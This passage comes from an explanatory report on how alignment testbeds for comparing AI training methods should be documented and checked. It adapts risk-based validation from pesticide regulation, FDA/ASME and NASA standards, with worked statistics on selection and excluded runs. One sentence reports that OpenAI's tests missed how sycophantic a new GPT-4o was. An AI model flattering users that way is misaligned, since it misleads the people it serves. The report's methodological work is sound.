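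Zhou He acknowledges that nobody has yet run a controlled comparison of VISA with ODD. For now, the rules are most useful for finding omissions, such as a function that never runs. They also helped show exactly what prevented the third rebuild.

### What a testbed for training methods should record

ODD and TRACE cover much of what readers need to know about a testbed, but a comparison of training methods can go wrong in ways they don't cover. For simulations with language models, Zhou He recommends recording the exact model version, prompt, sampling settings and random seed. The other items in the list below are proposals based on errors described in earlier sections.

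| What to record | An error it would help expose |
|---|---|
| Exact version of every model, including judges and simulated users | A result that holds for only one model family, such as the large gains from random rewards on Qwen |
| Full prompts, including their layout | An effect of formatting, as when GPT-5.2 cooperated far less after a paragraph became a list |
| The judge's instructions, its handling of answer order and its agreement with people | A ranking that depends on the judge, as when a single GPT-4 prompt put best-of-1024 ahead of PPO |
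| Tuning budget for each method | A method that wins because its developers tuned it more than its rivals |
| Number of methods and variants tried | A winner that was merely lucky |
| Failed runs and the rule for excluding them | A method that scores well only when its training doesn't collapse |
| Held-out data, who saw it and how often they used it | A score inflated by repeated testing, such as the 0.97 in the first weak-to-strong search |

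How much a method's lead over the average means depends on how many methods were tried. If 150 methods are equally good and their scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best will appear about 4 points better than average. With five methods, the expected lead is only about 1.7 points. A 4-point lead is therefore decent evidence that a method is better than average when five were compared, but almost no evidence when 150 were.

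Excluding failed runs can reverse a ranking. Suppose method A averages 64 in three training runs but collapses to 30 in two others, while method B averages 60 over five runs. A ranks higher if the researchers exclude its two failed runs, but its average over all five is 50.4. Excluding a run may be justified, for instance if a power cut caused the failure, so the record should give the reason for each exclusion.

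Reporting what a study left out also helps readers. Dubois and colleagues, for example, said that they had dropped two methods before the human evaluation.

The timing of the record also matters, because researchers can't adjust their description of a method or claim to fit results they haven't seen. Chen and colleagues required their AI agents to write this description before seeing the results, and the TRAILS audit card has the same requirement.

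### When reporting becomes box-ticking

Critics of reporting rules object that people fill in the form to satisfy a journal and nobody reads it. Grimm and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They describe some ODD descriptions as sloppy and incomplete, and suspect that reviewers read the long ones in supplements less carefully. An accurate form can also mislead. A ticked box marked "capability checked" would have been accurate for all ten methods that Chen and colleagues reported, but it would not have shown how large a drop in capability their check could miss.

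Forms are less likely to become a formality if they require numbers and files that other people can use. The training system can log every run, so that researchers don't have to remember how many methods they tried. An outsider can then rerun a few of them, chosen at random. If 5 of 20 reported results are badly wrong, rerunning 3 of the 20 has a 60% chance of including at least one of the wrong ones, and rerunning 6 has an 87% chance. Knowing that their results may be checked also gives researchers a reason to keep accurate records.

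Requiring less documentation also limits box-ticking. A researcher who wants to try an idea on a small model shouldn't have to write a 30-page document first.

### How other fields match checking to the decision

Pesticide regulators begin with cheap tests and require more realistic ones when the cheap ones can't rule out a danger. According to Grimm, they divide the expected exposure by a measure of toxicity, such as the dose that kills half of the test animals. If animals will encounter 2 units of a pesticide and the lethal dose is 100, the ratio is 0.02. Regulators then apply a safety factor to account for uncertainty. With a factor of 10, the ratio must stay below 0.1, so the pesticide passes. With a factor of 100, the limit is 0.01, so the pesticide fails and would need further evidence, which can go as far as field experiments. Grimm calls the safety factors "fully arbitrary" and argues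 that ecological models could make the assessment more realistic.

Regulators then have to decide whether to trust the models. Grimm points out that a model may be buried in thousands of pages, and that most regulators have neither the training nor the time to check it. They may be tempted to reject all models, or to accept one because someone else has. Grimm suggests starting with a few screening questions about the model's purpose, its assumptions and the evidence that it is realistic, with a TRACE document available for anyone who needs more detail.

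Medicine has a more explicit system. In 2018 the engineering society ASME published V&V 40, a standard for simulations of medical devices, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on it in guidance issued in 2023. Developers first state the question and exactly how the simulation will help to answer it. They then assess two things:

- **Model influence** is how much the decision depends on the simulation compared with other evidence.
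- **Decision consequence** is how serious the harm would be if the decision turned out to be wrong.

A simulation needs more rigorous checks the more a decision relies on it and the more harm a wrong decision could do. Suppose engineers simulate how a pump damages blood cells. The simulation needs more checking if it replaces laboratory tests than if it supplements them. It also needs more if the pump will keep a patient alive for weeks than if a patient will use it during one short operation.

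NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, considers the same two questions. It rates a simulation from 0 to 4 on each of several factors, including verification, validation, the quality of its inputs and its history of use. Separate ratings make it harder to overlook that a simulation with excellent code has not been compared with reality. NASA first issued the standard in 2008, following the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers had assessed the damage from a piece of foam using a program based on tests with far smaller debris. Applying a ranking of training methods from a small AI model to a much larger one also goes beyond the range of the tests.

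### Three uses of an alignment testbed

The table below is a proposal for applying the same two questions to three uses of one alignment testbed. ASME, the FDA and NASA did not write these rules for such testbeds.

| Use | Influence of the testbed | Consequence of an error | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating ideas | Low, because every promising idea gets further tests | A few days of wasted work | Correct code, a few random seeds, a record of models and prompts |
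| Making a shortlist | High for rejected methods, lower for the rest | Losing the best method | Also a comparison with real rankings of similar methods, a second model family, and tests of some rejected methods |
| Choosing a method for a production model | High, unless other evidence also counts | Possible harm to millions of users | Also an independent rebuild, planted faults, and direct tests on the large model and in the finished product |

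An unreliable testbed can still generate good ideas, and later tests will expose most of the bad ones. The main danger is that people forget how little checking a result received. A year later, somebody may cite it as a reason to use a training method in a real product, much as readers mistook *The Limits to Growth* for a forecast. Builders can reduce this risk by stating the intended use next to the result, and anyone planning a more serious use should assess the testbed again.

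**Making a shortlist.** The next round of tests will probably catch a bad method that gets onto the shortlist, but nobody may ever find out that a good one was left off. A developer should therefore estimate how often the testbed would exclude the best candidate, which the bell-curve model used earlier for 150 candidates can do roughly. If simulated and real gains have a correlation of 0.87, the best method has about an 80% chance of being among the top five in simulation. At a correlation of 0.37, its chance is less than 20%, and the developer would need a shortlist of more than 60 methods to raise it to 80%.

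Developers can check for this mistake by adding a few randomly chosen rejects to the next round. If the rejects do about as well as the shortlisted methods, the testbed isn't helping to choose between methods. This check would also have helped in the first weak-to-strong study, which may have rejected methods that need a larger model.

**Choosing a method for a production model.** A developer can either check the testbed more thoroughly or make the decision depend on it less. Testing the production model directly reduces that dependence, but only if the tests can reveal errors that the testbed misses. OpenAI's offline tests and its trial with users, for example, both failed to show how sycophantic the new GPT-4o was.

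A calculation can help set the budget for checking. Suppose a developer's records show that the testbed picks the worse of two similar methods 30% of the time, and that direct tests would reduce this to 10%. If the wrong choice would cost $10 million, the tests are worth up to $2 million. If it would cost $50,000 in wasted research, they are worth up to $10,000. The calculation is much less useful for rare disasters, because nobody can estimate their probability or cost with any confidence. For those, a developer could set a minimum standard in advance, such as catching every planted fault of a certain strength, and refuse to use the method if that standard isn't met.

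The ratings are also open to abuse, since a team that wants to release a model soon has a reason to understate the consequences of an error. Makers of medical devices have to defend their ratings to the FDA. An AI company could copy part of this arrangement by having people who did not build the testbed, and whose pay does not depend on the release date, assign the ratings.
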